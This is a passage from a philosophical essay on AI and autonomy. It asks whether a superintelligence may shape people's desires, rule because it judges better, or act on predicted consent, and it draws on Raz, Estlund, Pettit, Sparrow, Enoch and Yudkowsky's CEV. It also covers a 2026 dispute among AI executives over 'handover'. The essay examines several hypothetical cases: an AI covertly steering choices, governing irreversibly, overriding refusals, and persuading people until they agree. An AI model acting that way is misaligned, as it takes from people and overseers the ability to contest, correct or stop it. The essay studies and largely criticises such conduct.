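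Some compatibilists reply that Plum and Ernie are free. Frankfurt thought that if a person wholeheartedly identifies with the desires he acts on, it doesn't matter how he came to have them. Michael McKenna defended a more cautious version in 2008. He begins with the ordinary man in a deterministic world, who is not obviously unfree, and works back towards the buttons, asking at each step why Plum should now have lost his freedom. This at least shows that Pereboom's series can be argued in both directions. But compatibilists who argue this way must accept that a person may be free while someone else presses buttons to direct his reasoning, and many are reluctant to accept that.

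Other compatibilists think the history of a motive matters. In an earlier book, *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes Ann, a philosopher who works tirelessly because of values she developed over many years, and Beth, an equally gifted colleague who prefers a more relaxed life. Their dean has Beth brainwashed overnight to give her the same values as Ann. Both women now work long hours and approve of doing so, but only Ann seems to govern herself. The brainwashers replaced Beth's own values without appealing to her judgement.

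The shaped Nadia resembles Beth if the AI adjusted her brain so that money bored her. But the AI could instead have sent her good novels and introduced her to translators, as a grandmother might if she wanted a translator in the family. People have always shaped one another's wants. If that alone destroyed freedom, nobody would ever have been free, and the AI would have taken no freedom from Nadia.

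The important differences seem to be whether the influence passed through Nadia's own judgement, so that she could have read the novels and found them dull, and whether she could discover what the AI was doing and object. An AI that knew exactly which novels would win her over and hid its purpose would satisfy neither condition very well, even if it never touched her brain. Asking her afterwards whether she minds won't settle the matter, because the AI may have changed her attitude to that too.

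The refusal depends little on who wins the argument over Plum. Libertarians can say that the brainwashed Beth has lost freedom, and so can compatibilists who care about history, though for different reasons. Those who side with Frankfurt can still say that the dean wronged her, because he had no right to choose her values even if she is now free when she acts on them.

### Why would a good god leave people free?

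An AI that could make people want what is good for them would face the question of whether it should, and philosophers have long asked a similar question about God. In *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974), Alvin Plantinga defended belief in God against the argument that a good and all-powerful being would not allow evil. He suggested that a world in which people freely do more good than evil may be better than a world with no free people. God can create free people, but if he causes them to do only what is right, they do not do it freely. So a good God might have to allow some evil for people to be free.

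J. L. Mackie had already raised the main difficulty in "Evil and Omnipotence" (1955). He asked why God couldn't have made people who always freely choose what is good, since people sometimes do, and someone could do so every time without contradiction. The underground man's opponents promise something similar when they assure him that nobody is touching his free will, and that they only want it to coincide, of its own accord, with his real interests.

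Plantinga agreed that such people are possible, but denied that God could be sure of creating them. In his example, suppose that Curley, a corrupt mayor, would freely take a bribe if someone offered it to him in certain circumstances. Then God cannot put Curley in those circumstances and have him freely refuse, because whether he refuses is up to Curley. God can only change the circumstances or create somebody else. For all anyone knows, every person God could have created would have done wrong at least once.

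Plantinga relied on a libertarian view of freedom. If compatibilism is true, Mackie's question is much harder to answer, because God could give people good characters and let them act accordingly. An AI could likewise try to make people generous, patient and fond of exercise. They would then choose whatever the AI considered best, and their choices would be free in Frankfurt's sense.

Even libertarian freedom gives less protection than it appears to. An AI that can't cause Nadia to choose the publisher can still control when the offers arrive, which one she reads first and whether she has slept well. In the comments on *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a reader imagines an AI that arranges the inputs to someone's decisions so precisely that he sips his water at 10:04:22 rather than three seconds later, because that is very slightly better. The reader calls this a total loss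 of control, though not necessarily of agency. Suppose Nadia makes twenty choices, each open in the libertarian sense, with an even chance of going the AI's way. About ten will go its way. If the AI arranges her circumstances so that each chance rises to nine in ten, about eighteen will, even though every choice is still open.

An important difference from God is that an AI would be dealing with people who already have values, as the dean was with Beth. Mackie's good people would have been good from the start, so God would not have replaced anyone's values by making them. Nadia therefore has a complaint that a newly created person would not have. That complaint gives less protection to children who have yet to form their values, and an AI that brought them up could make them into adults who liked being guided.

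Plantinga's defence also gives less support to refusing an AI's help than it seems to. He only wanted to show that God and evil *could* exist together, so he only needed it to be possible that freedom is worth the evil it permits. Someone who refuses an AI's help on these grounds has to show that freedom actually is worth that evil. Protecting the freedom to choose also doesn't mean permitting everything people choose to do. An AI could leave Fred free to decide to kill Steve and still take away the knife, much as most believers in free will expect the police to do.

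### Freedom on each theory

The table shows whether each kind of treatment reduces Nadia's freedom of choice. Its columns separate compatibilists who consider only her present motives from those who also consider where those motives came from.

| | Compatibilists: present motives | Compatibilists: history of motives | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | No | No | No, though near-perfect prediction may suggest that she never had any |
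| Acting first | Removes an occasion to use it | Removes an occasion to use it | Removes an occasion to use it |
| Standby | No, if the AI never acts | No, if the AI never acts | Disputed |
| Shaping | No, if she endorses the result | Yes, if the AI bypassed her judgement | Yes, if it settles her choice, and less clearly if it only changes the odds |

Hard determinists have no column because they think Nadia had no free will to begin with. Pereboom reaches nearly the same conclusion without assuming determinism, since he thinks nobody has the freedom needed to truly deserve praise or blame. But he thinks people can still deliberate and act on what they learn, so he could object to an AI that stopped Nadia from doing so. The refusal should therefore rest on the risk that she loses her ordinary ability to think about two jobs and take one, not on an ultimate freedom from earlier causes that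 she may not have.

Free will strengthens the case for refusal most when an AI shapes what people want. Personal sovereignty by itself protects Nadia's decision, but an AI can shape her wants and still leave that decision formally in her hands. Free will adds little against an AI that acts first, because those who refuse can already object that the decision was hers to make. Prediction by itself may invade her privacy, and it makes the other three kinds of treatment possible, but it does not make her less free.

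CEV is mainly a way of acting in advance, on predictions of what people would want, but once running it would also shape people. Yudkowsky notes that the system's output would be a major force shaping the future it predicts, and in 2004 he was still working out how to keep this from becoming an endless loop. If the system consulted people who had grown up in the world it made, it would have helped produce many of their wants.

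## Whether superior judgment gives a right to rule

Nadia's new town has about 40,000 residents and a river that floods. The council must either build a wall along the bank or move the 200 households nearest the water to higher ground. Nadia can decide for herself where to rent, but she can't decide this alone, because everyone has to live with the result. Personal sovereignty doesn't help her much, since each of her neighbours has an equal claim. Suppose a superintelligence predicts floods better than any engineer and knows better than the residents which plan they would favour after long reflection. Someone has to decide for all of them, and the AI would decide best.

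*Legitimacy* is the right to make decisions that bind others, not the ability to make good ones. The refusal's second claim, applied to a town, a country or humanity, is that the AI's ability to make good decisions doesn't give it the right to make binding ones.

### Complying better by obeying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a careful case for deferring to a better judge in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He starts from the reasons people already have, whatever anyone tells them to do. The residents, for example, have reason to stay dry, keep their homes and not waste money. According to Raz's *normal justification thesis*, one party normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with her own reasons by treating the first party's directives as binding than by weighing those reasons herself.

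Treating a directive as binding means letting it replace one's own judgment. Suppose the AI is right about 95 in 100 yes-or-no questions on flood defence and Nadia about 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. She will be right 95 per cent of the time if she always follows the AI, but only 70 per cent if she follows it only when she agrees with it, the same as if she had never asked. In every 1,000 questions they will disagree on 320, and the AI will be right on 285 of those.

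Existing governments pass Raz's test only for some people on some matters. Raz says a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety, or over a villager who has spent his life beside a river on how to conserve it. A superintelligence would know more than either of them, so its authority would have few such exceptions, and it would not need to have been elected. The usual complaint against tyrants, that they make people serve ends that are not their own, would not apply either, because the superintelligence would be serving the residents' own reasons.

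Raz distinguishes reasons from wants. He thinks people can have reason to look after their health even if they don't care about it and still wouldn't after much reflection. An AI that acts on people's volitions therefore passes his test only where those volitions match their reasons, as they presumably do for staying dry.

### Matters better decided than decided well

Raz limited this argument in a 2006 essay, "The Problem of Authority", adding that authority extends only to matters on which it is more important to act rightly than to decide for oneself. A perfect matchmaker might find Nadia a better husband than she would find, but most people think it is better to choose a spouse badly than to have someone else choose. By contrast, hardly anyone has a reason to prefer her own guess to the correct figure for the height of a flood wall.

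A town's decisions often combine questions that expertise can answer with questions that residents may have good reason to decide themselves. How high the water will rise is the first kind. Whether to give up the old riverside, with its chapel and its graves, is partly the second, because it affects what sort of place the town will be. If the AI also told residents which questions to decide themselves, they would be relying on its judgment about when to defer to it.

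This limit protects deciding *for oneself*, and a voter hardly does that. Nadia has one vote in 40,000, which will almost never change the result. An AI that replaced the vote would therefore take almost no individual influence from her, but it would end her town's government by its own people. When colonies became independent, the average citizen also gained almost no individual influence over the government, yet millions of people wanted self-rule, including many who expected worse administration for a while. They evidently valued being governed by one another, as equals, for reasons other than the size of their own vote. That doesn't show that self-rule outweighs everything else, and a town about to drown might reasonably give up some of it.

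Raz's 2006 essay also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise following it would improve their conduct only by luck. This requirement is more damaging to the AI's claim to authority, because the residents can check flood forecasts against the river but have no such check on forecasts of their own reflective wants. On Raz's view, then, an AI could have authority over flood heights but none over what people want, even if it were equally good at predicting both.

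Some philosophers reject the thesis even where all its conditions hold. Stephen Darwall points out that someone might save for retirement much more sensibly if she treated a financial expert's instructions as binding. If she ignored him, she would be foolish but would not wrong him, and he could not demand that she obey. It seems that a person can have good reason to follow someone who has no right to rule her.

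### Experts and bosses

David Estlund, an American political philosopher, made this distinction central to *Democratic Authority* (2008). He divides the case for *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best, into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than the rest which these are, and that their knowledge justifies their ruling the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims but replies to the third, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

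Instead of expertise, Estlund requires a justification that is acceptable to all *qualified* points of view, so a racist who won't share a government with his neighbours doesn't get a veto. But people who agree that somebody in town is wisest can still reasonably disagree about who it is, and Estlund thinks any candidate would face qualified objections. Some of Nadia's neighbours may doubt that a machine can understand what a graveyard means to a family, and others may distrust the company that trained it. The AI is by assumption the better judge, so these neighbours are mistaken, but that doesn't make them unreasonable.

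Estlund also worries that rulers chosen for their education might share biases that nobody has yet identified, and these could do more harm than the education does good. The problem would be worse with a single AI governing everyone, since there would be no second ruler with different biases to compare it with.

However, Estlund's view supports the refusal less than it might seem to. He denies that fairness is enough to give democracy authority, because a coin toss between the two flood plans would be perfectly fair. In his view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and better ones than any rival that people could all reasonably accept. If everyone with a qualified point of view came to accept an AI's record on flood defence, Estlund's argument would not rule out letting the AI decide about flood defence.

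Much also depends on who counts as qualified. If only people who accept superintelligent rule count, the AI gets its authority very easily. Estlund answers that the definition of "qualified" must be acceptable to everyone it counts as qualified, but a closed sect whose members recognise only one another's objections could meet that condition. He therefore has to say that one group is the right one, and those who favour the AI may dispute his choice.

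Estlund also describes a kind of authority that needs nobody's agreement. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help with the wounded. The passenger says he doesn't accept her authority, but Estlund thinks he is under it anyway, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. This is probably the best support available for Yudkowsky's description of CEV as emergency first aid. But the attendant's authority covers only help for the wounded, and it ends when the ambulances arrive. She also has it mostly because someone had to direct the passengers and she was there, rather than because of superior judgement.

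### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that once computers had control, people might be lucky enough to be kept as pets. Elon Musk has long made a similar prediction, and Mills reports that he recently repeated it, using Labradors as the example. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that being kept as pets would itself be a disaster, because a pet is not free however well its owner treats it.

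Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Pettit. On Pettit's definition, one party *dominates* another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to track people's interests as they judge them. A well-ordered democracy, which Sparrow describes as hostage to reason, interferes constantly through taxes and speed limits, but citizens can contest what it does and remove those who do it.

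Sparrow considers three answers that defenders of friendly AI might give. The first is that the AI would interfere only for people's good, but a benevolent dictator can say the same. The second is that the AI would carry out people's wishes without deciding what they should wish for, as an executive does for a legislature. Sparrow accepts that AI can often be a tool in this way. But he thinks people would lose their final check on an executive, the ability to overthrow it, if that executive were a superintelligence, because most writers on the subject assume that it could outwit any attempt.

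The remaining answer is that the AI's builders could guarantee its friendliness. Sparrow replies that even if the AI would never harm people, they would still live at its mercy as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could never come to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. The limit would also fix the AI's idea of people's interests, which might be wrong. He also wonders whether a machine with hardwired desires would be an agent. If it were not, it could hardly be a master. It would be more like a dam, which could drown a town but doesn't dominate it, and the residents would have to worry about whoever had designed it.

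The dispute is about what freedom is. Defenders of negative liberty, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that people are unfree to the extent that others prevent them from acting or probably would. This explains most of what is wrong with having a master, since masters are seldom reliably kind. But if the probability of interference is zero, there is no loss of freedom on this view, whereas Sparrow thinks the loss is as great as before. No human master could have provided such a clear test of the two views. Sparrow's best evidence is how people behave when they depend on someone's goodwill. He says many women and many employees know what it is like to anticipate a powerful person's moods and avoid provoking him. A resident would have reason to behave like that if they were only fairly certain of the AI's goodwill, but not if they were completely certain.

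Thomas Simpson objects that enough of a person's neighbours could always gang up on them, so by Pettit's standard nobody has ever been free. Republicans can answer that the neighbours would first have to organise, and that other people would resist them. A superintelligence might not need anyone's help, so Sparrow's argument applies more strongly to it than Pettit's does to an ordinary town.

Contesting a decision also requires understanding it. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) revives an argument that the bioethicist Nick Agar made in 2010 against radically enhanced human beings. Agar held that their benevolence would not protect other people's autonomy, because a power that people can't comprehend still rules them even when it means well. Hughes, one of Agar's original targets, still rejects the argument about enhanced humans but accepts it about alien machine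 minds.

Sparrow concludes that people who believe AI research may lead to superintelligence should reconsider doing it at all. He accepts that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, but says they should regard that prospect as a threat.

### An instrument or a master

CEV seems to avoid some of this problem, because its only aims would come from people. But Yudkowsky's remark that humanity would not be handing its destiny to an external god would probably not satisfy Sparrow, who could reply that humanity would still be handing its destiny to a god, even if that god's aims came from people.

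Pettit gives an example that helps decide between them. Someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and makes him promise to return it only at a day's notice. That evening she asks for it and he refuses. He interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can end the arrangement tomorrow.

A machine that acted on the residents' volitions would resemble this friend in refusing them what they asked for today because of something they wanted more. But the drinker gave her instructions in person, and the machine would be following instructions that nobody had given. She can also get the key back by asking, whereas under CEV the residents could end the arrangement only if the system predicted that wiser versions of them would want to. The machine is more like a friend who takes the key unasked because he has correctly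 worked out that she would thank him, and who will return it when he works out that she should have it.

Pettit's phrase about people's interests as they themselves judge them could refer to the judgements of the extrapolated residents or to those of the people who actually live in the town. CEV is forced to track the first, so on that reading it dominates no one, but on the second reading it dominates the residents. Pettit seems to mean the second, since he wants public discussion in which people may speak for themselves, and extrapolated residents can't take part in one. Yudkowsky would also prefer that the system not explain itself, so the residents could not argue with its reasons.

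His remark about the external god correctly describes where the system's aims would come from, but whether the system dominates people depends on who can stop it. A system would be the town's instrument if the actual residents could choose, even foolishly, to halt or redirect it. CEV would not give them that power at the start.

### The handover dispute of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the companies that hope to build a superintelligence began to quarrel publicly over these questions. Participants used the word *handover* to mean transferring the government of human affairs to AI systems.

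On 22 October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard attacking what he called the industry's silent consensus. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture and presented as his own view, not OpenAI's, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods. If people only slow the company down, its managers have a strong incentive to give up control. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose their leading role in commerce, and in time perhaps in politics. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry agree on this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

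Nobody in Ball's example claims a right to rule. The managers give way one at a time because their competitors have, so there is no claim to test with Raz's and Estlund's arguments. Ball thinks believers in the silent consensus have overestimated the speed of the change. He says someone who heard today's systems described five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment than there is now. He admits that he could be wrong and that, if autonomous companies do start to outcompete human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go.

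Other executives addressed the subject in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that offering people a cure for cancer in return for giving up all agency, control and voice in the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. Common Dreams reports that he thought everyone could have more agency in the future, but probably only if the whole industry left its default path.

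OpenAI has gone furthest in describing an alternative. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Agar makes a similar point. The company suggests measuring intelligence partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, and raising the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

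On 25 November, Mills reported for the news site Axios that many people inside Anthropic hold the opposite view. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, she described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also listed earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, that AI systems may one day lead research groups and give orders to humans, and that a future economy might let AI systems distribute resources based on what the systems thought worth rewarding in people. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

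The report relies on unnamed sources, and most of the named critics work for Anthropic's competitors. It also cites an old company slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A writer for Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and quotes more of it. The phrase appears in brackets within a question about the company's vision, so although it is embarrassing, it is weak evidence of a plan.

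Amodei replied the same day that surrendering human free will to AI was absurd and that turning over governance to AI would be terrible. He wrote that his argument from autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". A well-made superintelligence would not be selfish or badly informed, as autocrats are usually said to be, but it would still face the objection Estlund raises against rule by experts, that nobody gave it the right to decide.

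He also accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based" positioning. He wrote that they repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate the same tasks as everyone else's. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, sided with him against the slogans.

### Automating a task and handing over a government

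Amodei complained that the Axios report confused handing over governance with letting an AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software. In the full post in NDTV Profit, he says that automation will save many lives, but that people may want limits where AI builds the next generation of AI, where it destroys jobs too quickly, where nobody can trust its work on safety, or where people would rather do something themselves. He thinks no single decision-maker should settle all these questions.

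The distinction is sound, but it depends on whether people can reject or reverse what the AI does, not on the size or difficulty of the task. Designing a cancer drug is harder than setting a country's drug budget, yet an AI that designs the drug governs nobody as long as a regulator can reject it and a patient can decline it. If an AI sets the budget and nobody can reverse its decisions, it governs everyone. The same test applies to Amodei's earlier remarks. Letting a car brake by itself does not hand over government if a parliament can change the laws it operates under. AI systems that distribute a society's resources would be making many of the decisions that parliaments exist to debate, so that arrangement fits his present position only if people enact it and can repeal it. His reply defended his remarks on autonomous weapons but did not discuss his remark on distributing resources.

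With weapons, the line can fail even when elected politicians give every order. Earlier in 2026, Ball argued in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of very large numbers of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can fight and administer, and data centres produce the revenue, a government may no longer need anyone's agreement. Policing a street is a specific task in Amodei's sense, but automating all such tasks would remove the check that Sparrow says makes a government hostage to reason. People would then be dominated by whoever commanded the machines, who might well be human. Amodei also sees this danger. He says his company risked its future by refusing to let its existing models be used for autonomous weapons, though he thinks democracies might one day need such weapons.

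### Losing authority and losing free will

The slogan about surrendering free will confuses the dispute further. In a New York Times essay, republished by a Bulgarian site as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* ("Artificial intelligence can make us richer than ever"), the columnist Ezra Klein imagines a red button. If Americans press it, China becomes so advanced that they can barely follow developments at the frontier of science or world politics. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, but they can never take control back.

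Americans who pressed the button would keep their free will. They could still marry, change jobs and quarrel about religion, and their choices would be as much their own as before, but they would lose their say over the conditions under which they made them. Klein's example is about AI, which has China's role in the future that many technologists hope for, and people in that future would also keep their free will but lose this say. In Nadia's town, too, people can lose one without losing the other.

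| What happens in the town | Who can overrule the result? | Does anyone lose free will? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI draws up two flood plans and the council picks one | The council | No |
| An AI picks a plan and nobody can reverse it | Nobody | No |
| An AI secretly works on the residents until they all want the wall, and the council then votes for it | The council, but only formally | Yes, on views that consider where motives come from |

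Most of the positions concern the second row. An objection to it based on free will is easy to answer, because everyone will still be free to choose their own lunch. That reply doesn't answer the objection that the residents have lost their authority over the town.

### Reasons for human primacy, and who agreed

The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* argues that Ball has no good reason why people in particular should stay in charge. By the magazine's account, Ball said in his lecture that humanity's history of building civilisation justifies its continued control, and called his attitude human chauvinism. The article argues that this is empty without an account of virtue. If all that matters is that the rulers are human, it says, people may end up choosing between a human autocracy and an AI one, and the AI would at least be competent.

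The criticism of Ball is justified, because if building a civilisation gives the builders a right to run it, AI systems that build most of the next century's civilisation will have a claim to run that one. But virtue is a worse foundation, because a superintelligence might be more virtuous than its subjects. Estlund and Pettit offer a ground that neither Ball nor the critic mentions: the people who have to live under a decision must be able to accept its authority or contest it. This applies to the residents of a flooding town even if they are neither wise nor good and did not build the town.

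The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more practical criticism, that none of the companies has a workable alternative to handover. He accepts that Amodei's denial matches Amodei's earlier statements. But he thinks every plan he has seen for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI is either unstable or worse than a handover, so the only real alternative is not to build it. The researcher Boaz Barak proposes using AI systems to monitor others and keep trustworthy ones ahead of untrustworthy ones. Mowshowitz points out that this needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. OpenAI's proposed limits are roughly such a cap, but they would work only if its rivals accepted them. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, makes the same complaint about Wang, who asked for meaningfully different actions without naming any.

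If Mowshowitz is right, those who reject a handover but keep building superintelligence are making a promise they can't keep. That wouldn't make the handover legitimate. A town that can't stop an invader has no workable alternative to occupation, but this gives the invader no right to govern it.

Amodei wants democratic control over how people use AI, but Obsolete argues that a democratic process for something so important would begin by asking whether to build it, and nobody has held a vote on that. Anthropic once worked with a non-profit to consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide its chatbot. Obsolete calls such exercises little more than market research, because the company decides whether to use the answers and never asks whether the product should exist. Obsolete acknowledges some merit in letting machines take over where they serve people's preferences better, but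 sees a great difference between individuals handing over particular decisions and a few technologists doing so permanently for everyone.

The writer adds that people would not have voted for the technology if asked. That may be true, but it is a prediction of what the public would decide, which is the kind of evidence CEV would act on. The complaint would stand even if a majority would have said yes, because the companies went ahead without asking.

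## Consent, delegation and the cost of refusing

One complaint about CEV is that nobody asked the public. A defender can reply that CEV includes a consultation of sorts, because it would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated selves rejected it.

### The escape clause

Yudkowsky thinks this is better than giving an AI a fixed list of principles, because people who write such lists rarely include a way to abandon them if they are wrong. He thinks CEV doesn't need a separate rule for stopping, since a system that does what people would want on reflection will stop if they would want it to. It would also respond to objections before anyone made them: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

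Suppose, to keep things simple, that everyone answers as Nadia does. There are four possibilities.

| What Nadia says about the system | What the AI predicts she would say on reflection | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Yes | No | Stops |
| No | Yes | Runs |
| No | No | Stops |

The system always follows the prediction, so Nadia's actual answer makes no difference. It would be similar if a gym let her cancel her membership only if its model of a fitter Nadia would want to cancel.

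Yudkowsky can reply that Nadia's refusal does count, because her extrapolated volition takes it into account. The reflective Nadia may well think that a firm refusal deserves respect. But the refusal then has only as much weight as the reflective Nadia gives it, so the reply assumes that she has the right to settle the matter, which is what the actual Nadia disputes.

Some circularity is unavoidable. No country could hold an election to decide who would vote in its first election, and Yudkowsky admits that programmers who leave decisions to humanity are themselves making a decision. But voters who dislike an election's rules can boycott it, campaign against the rules, and change them if enough other people agree, while under CEV only the predicted versions of people can do this.

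Yudkowsky allows some actual people to refuse before the system starts. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", he writes, meaning that the programmers may abandon a CEV but not adjust a running one. They might also appoint a Last Judge to inspect the predicted outcome and approve or stop it. Nadia doesn't work on the project, so neither option helps her. If she objected later, she might be arguing with her own extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky considers this silly and even harmful, because she would be inventing arguments against a good answer. His reasoning holds if the answer is good, but she has no way to check whether it is.

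### When "she would have agreed" is enough

People sometimes act on consent that nobody gave. Doctors give an unconscious woman a blood transfusion because she would have agreed if she had been awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, considers two reasons to doubt that this kind of consent matters. One is that permission has an effect only if someone gives it, just as water has to be there to relieve thirst. The other is that the consent seems redundant. The woman would have agreed because she wants to live, and her wish to live already seems a good enough reason to treat her.

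Enoch answers by comparing two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to her life. The other is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the frightened man, but finds it more troubling to treat the believer, even if she would have given up her faith had she been perfectly rational. Her predicted refusal matters because it expresses a commitment she identifies with. The doctors don't need to share her beliefs, and an equally deep commitment of another kind would have given them the same reason to hesitate.

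This suggests that autonomy includes *non-alienation*, which Enoch understands as living by one's own deep commitments. He distinguishes it from *sovereignty*, which is having the last say. In his example, his daughter won't pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but the salt on his food is his decision, and if he insists on it, what he would have said in other circumstances doesn't matter. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes protect people from alienation but can never satisfy their claim to sovereignty.

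The distinction helps explain why CEV can seem both considerate and high-handed. A system that worked as Yudkowsky intends might fit people's deep commitments better than any government has. Enoch accepts that such a fit would count in favour of a political arrangement, but adds that a dictatorship that perfectly suited everyone's commitments and gave them no say would still be a dictatorship.

A defender of CEV might say that humanity is more like the unconscious patient than the man who wants salt, since nobody alive can give an informed answer about the distant future. But the doctors rely on what the patient would have said because they can't ask her, whereas people can at least say whether they want such a system switched on.

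In *On Liberty*, Mill allows a passer-by to seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. A superintelligence would more often know that a bridge was certain to collapse, so Mill's permission would cover more cases. But it could usually warn people in seconds, in any language, so it would seldom lack the time to do so.

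Enoch also mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of someone who wants to borrow a book from an absent colleague. The colleague would gladly lend it if asked, but would resent anyone who took it without asking. Many people might feel the same way about an AI's plans for the world. A CEV that predicted their resentment correctly would have to ask them, and the escape clause might then lead to an actual vote.

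### If people saw the plan

They might well vote no. Yudkowsky thinks something about the future is guaranteed to horrify people alive today, however well things go. He compares them with Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would have been appalled that the federal government had abolished slavery, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. Even people who liked most of an AI's plan would each want to change something, and they would not all want the same changes.

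The comparison with 1800 is a weak objection to asking people. Slaveholders were deciding about other people's lives, and those people, who had the most at stake, had no vote. Someone can deny slaveholders a veto over other people's freedom and still think that Nadia should have one over changes to her own life. The changes between 1800 and 2000 also came gradually, and each generation accepted or resisted new ones after seeing how the earlier ones had turned out.

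An AI could work in the same way. It might offer a cure for malaria, then cheap electricity, and only much later something that would have shocked people at the start. This is a more promising way to get real consent, but it gives the AI a good deal of control over the answer. If it can predict how people will react to every possible order and wording, it can choose one that gets them to agree, without lying. Current AI systems already out-argue debating champions. People's consent would mean more if their rejection of a proposal were final. If the AI can keep bringing a proposal back in more persuasive words, their eventual agreement is weak evidence that they wanted it.

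### May people give the decision away?

Suppose Nadia has moved six times and is sick of choosing flats. She tells the AI to pick her flat every year from now on and to ignore her if she complains. If the choice is hers, she seems free to give it away, and anyone who stops her is overruling her for her own good.

Mill considers the extreme case of someone who sells himself into slavery. Courts in his day would not enforce such a contract, and he thinks they were right. He respects people's voluntary choices for the sake of their liberty, and because what someone chooses is probably desirable, or at least bearable, to him. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, and since he can't leave, his staying is no evidence that the life suits him. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

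The point about evidence loses its force against a superintelligence, which could tell whether the life suited Nadia without waiting to see if she left. Feinberg's reason for not enforcing slavery contracts, that a court could hardly be sure anyone had agreed to one voluntarily, has the same weakness. Mill's point about liberty is unaffected. If people should respect Nadia's decision because it is her life to run, they have the same reason to respect what she decides next year, which the contract requires them to ignore.

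Mill thought this reasoning applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any contract, except one about money, should leave people no freedom at all to withdraw. He cited the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt, who believed that the law should never hold people to personal services beyond a limited time. Mill found this too simple, because someone who encourages others to rely on a promise owes them something. An AI that chooses flats probably doesn't rely on Nadia's promise as a spouse might, so Humboldt's rule suits this case better than it suits marriage.

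Yet people sometimes bind themselves for good reasons. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. Psychiatrists and lawyers call similar arrangements *Ulysses contracts*. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might instruct her doctors, while she is well, to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses at the time.

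| Arrangement | Who gave the instruction? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia lets an AI choose her flat until further notice | Nadia | When she says so |
| A drinker gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard | The drinker | A day after she asks for the key |
| The crew ties Ulysses to the mast | Ulysses | When the ship has passed the Sirens |
| A man sells himself into slavery | The man | Never, unless his owner frees him |
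| CEV governs humanity | Nobody, though the AI predicts that wiser people would | When the AI predicts that wiser people would end it |

Ulysses asked to be tied up against a danger he could name, and he knew when the ropes would come off. He also wanted to get home alive both before and after the song. Over a longer commitment, what a person wants can change. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it, but fears that he will lose his ideals by then. He signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Suppose that he does ask at forty-five. He may be weaker than he was, or he may have learned something, and his wife has to decide whether to follow his earlier wishes or his present ones. Nadia's instruction would put the AI in the wife's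 position every year for the rest of Nadia's life.

People may also keep the right to take a decision back but lose the ability to do so. Mill warned of this when he wrote about governments. He thought that if the state ran the roads, railways, banks, insurance offices, universities and charities, the country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected parliament. The better the machinery worked, he thought, the greater the evil would be. People might hand services like these to an AI one at a time, with a right to reclaim each, and find after thirty years that nobody knew how to run the waterworks. To be able to take the services back, they would have to go on training engineers even when they didn't seem to need them.

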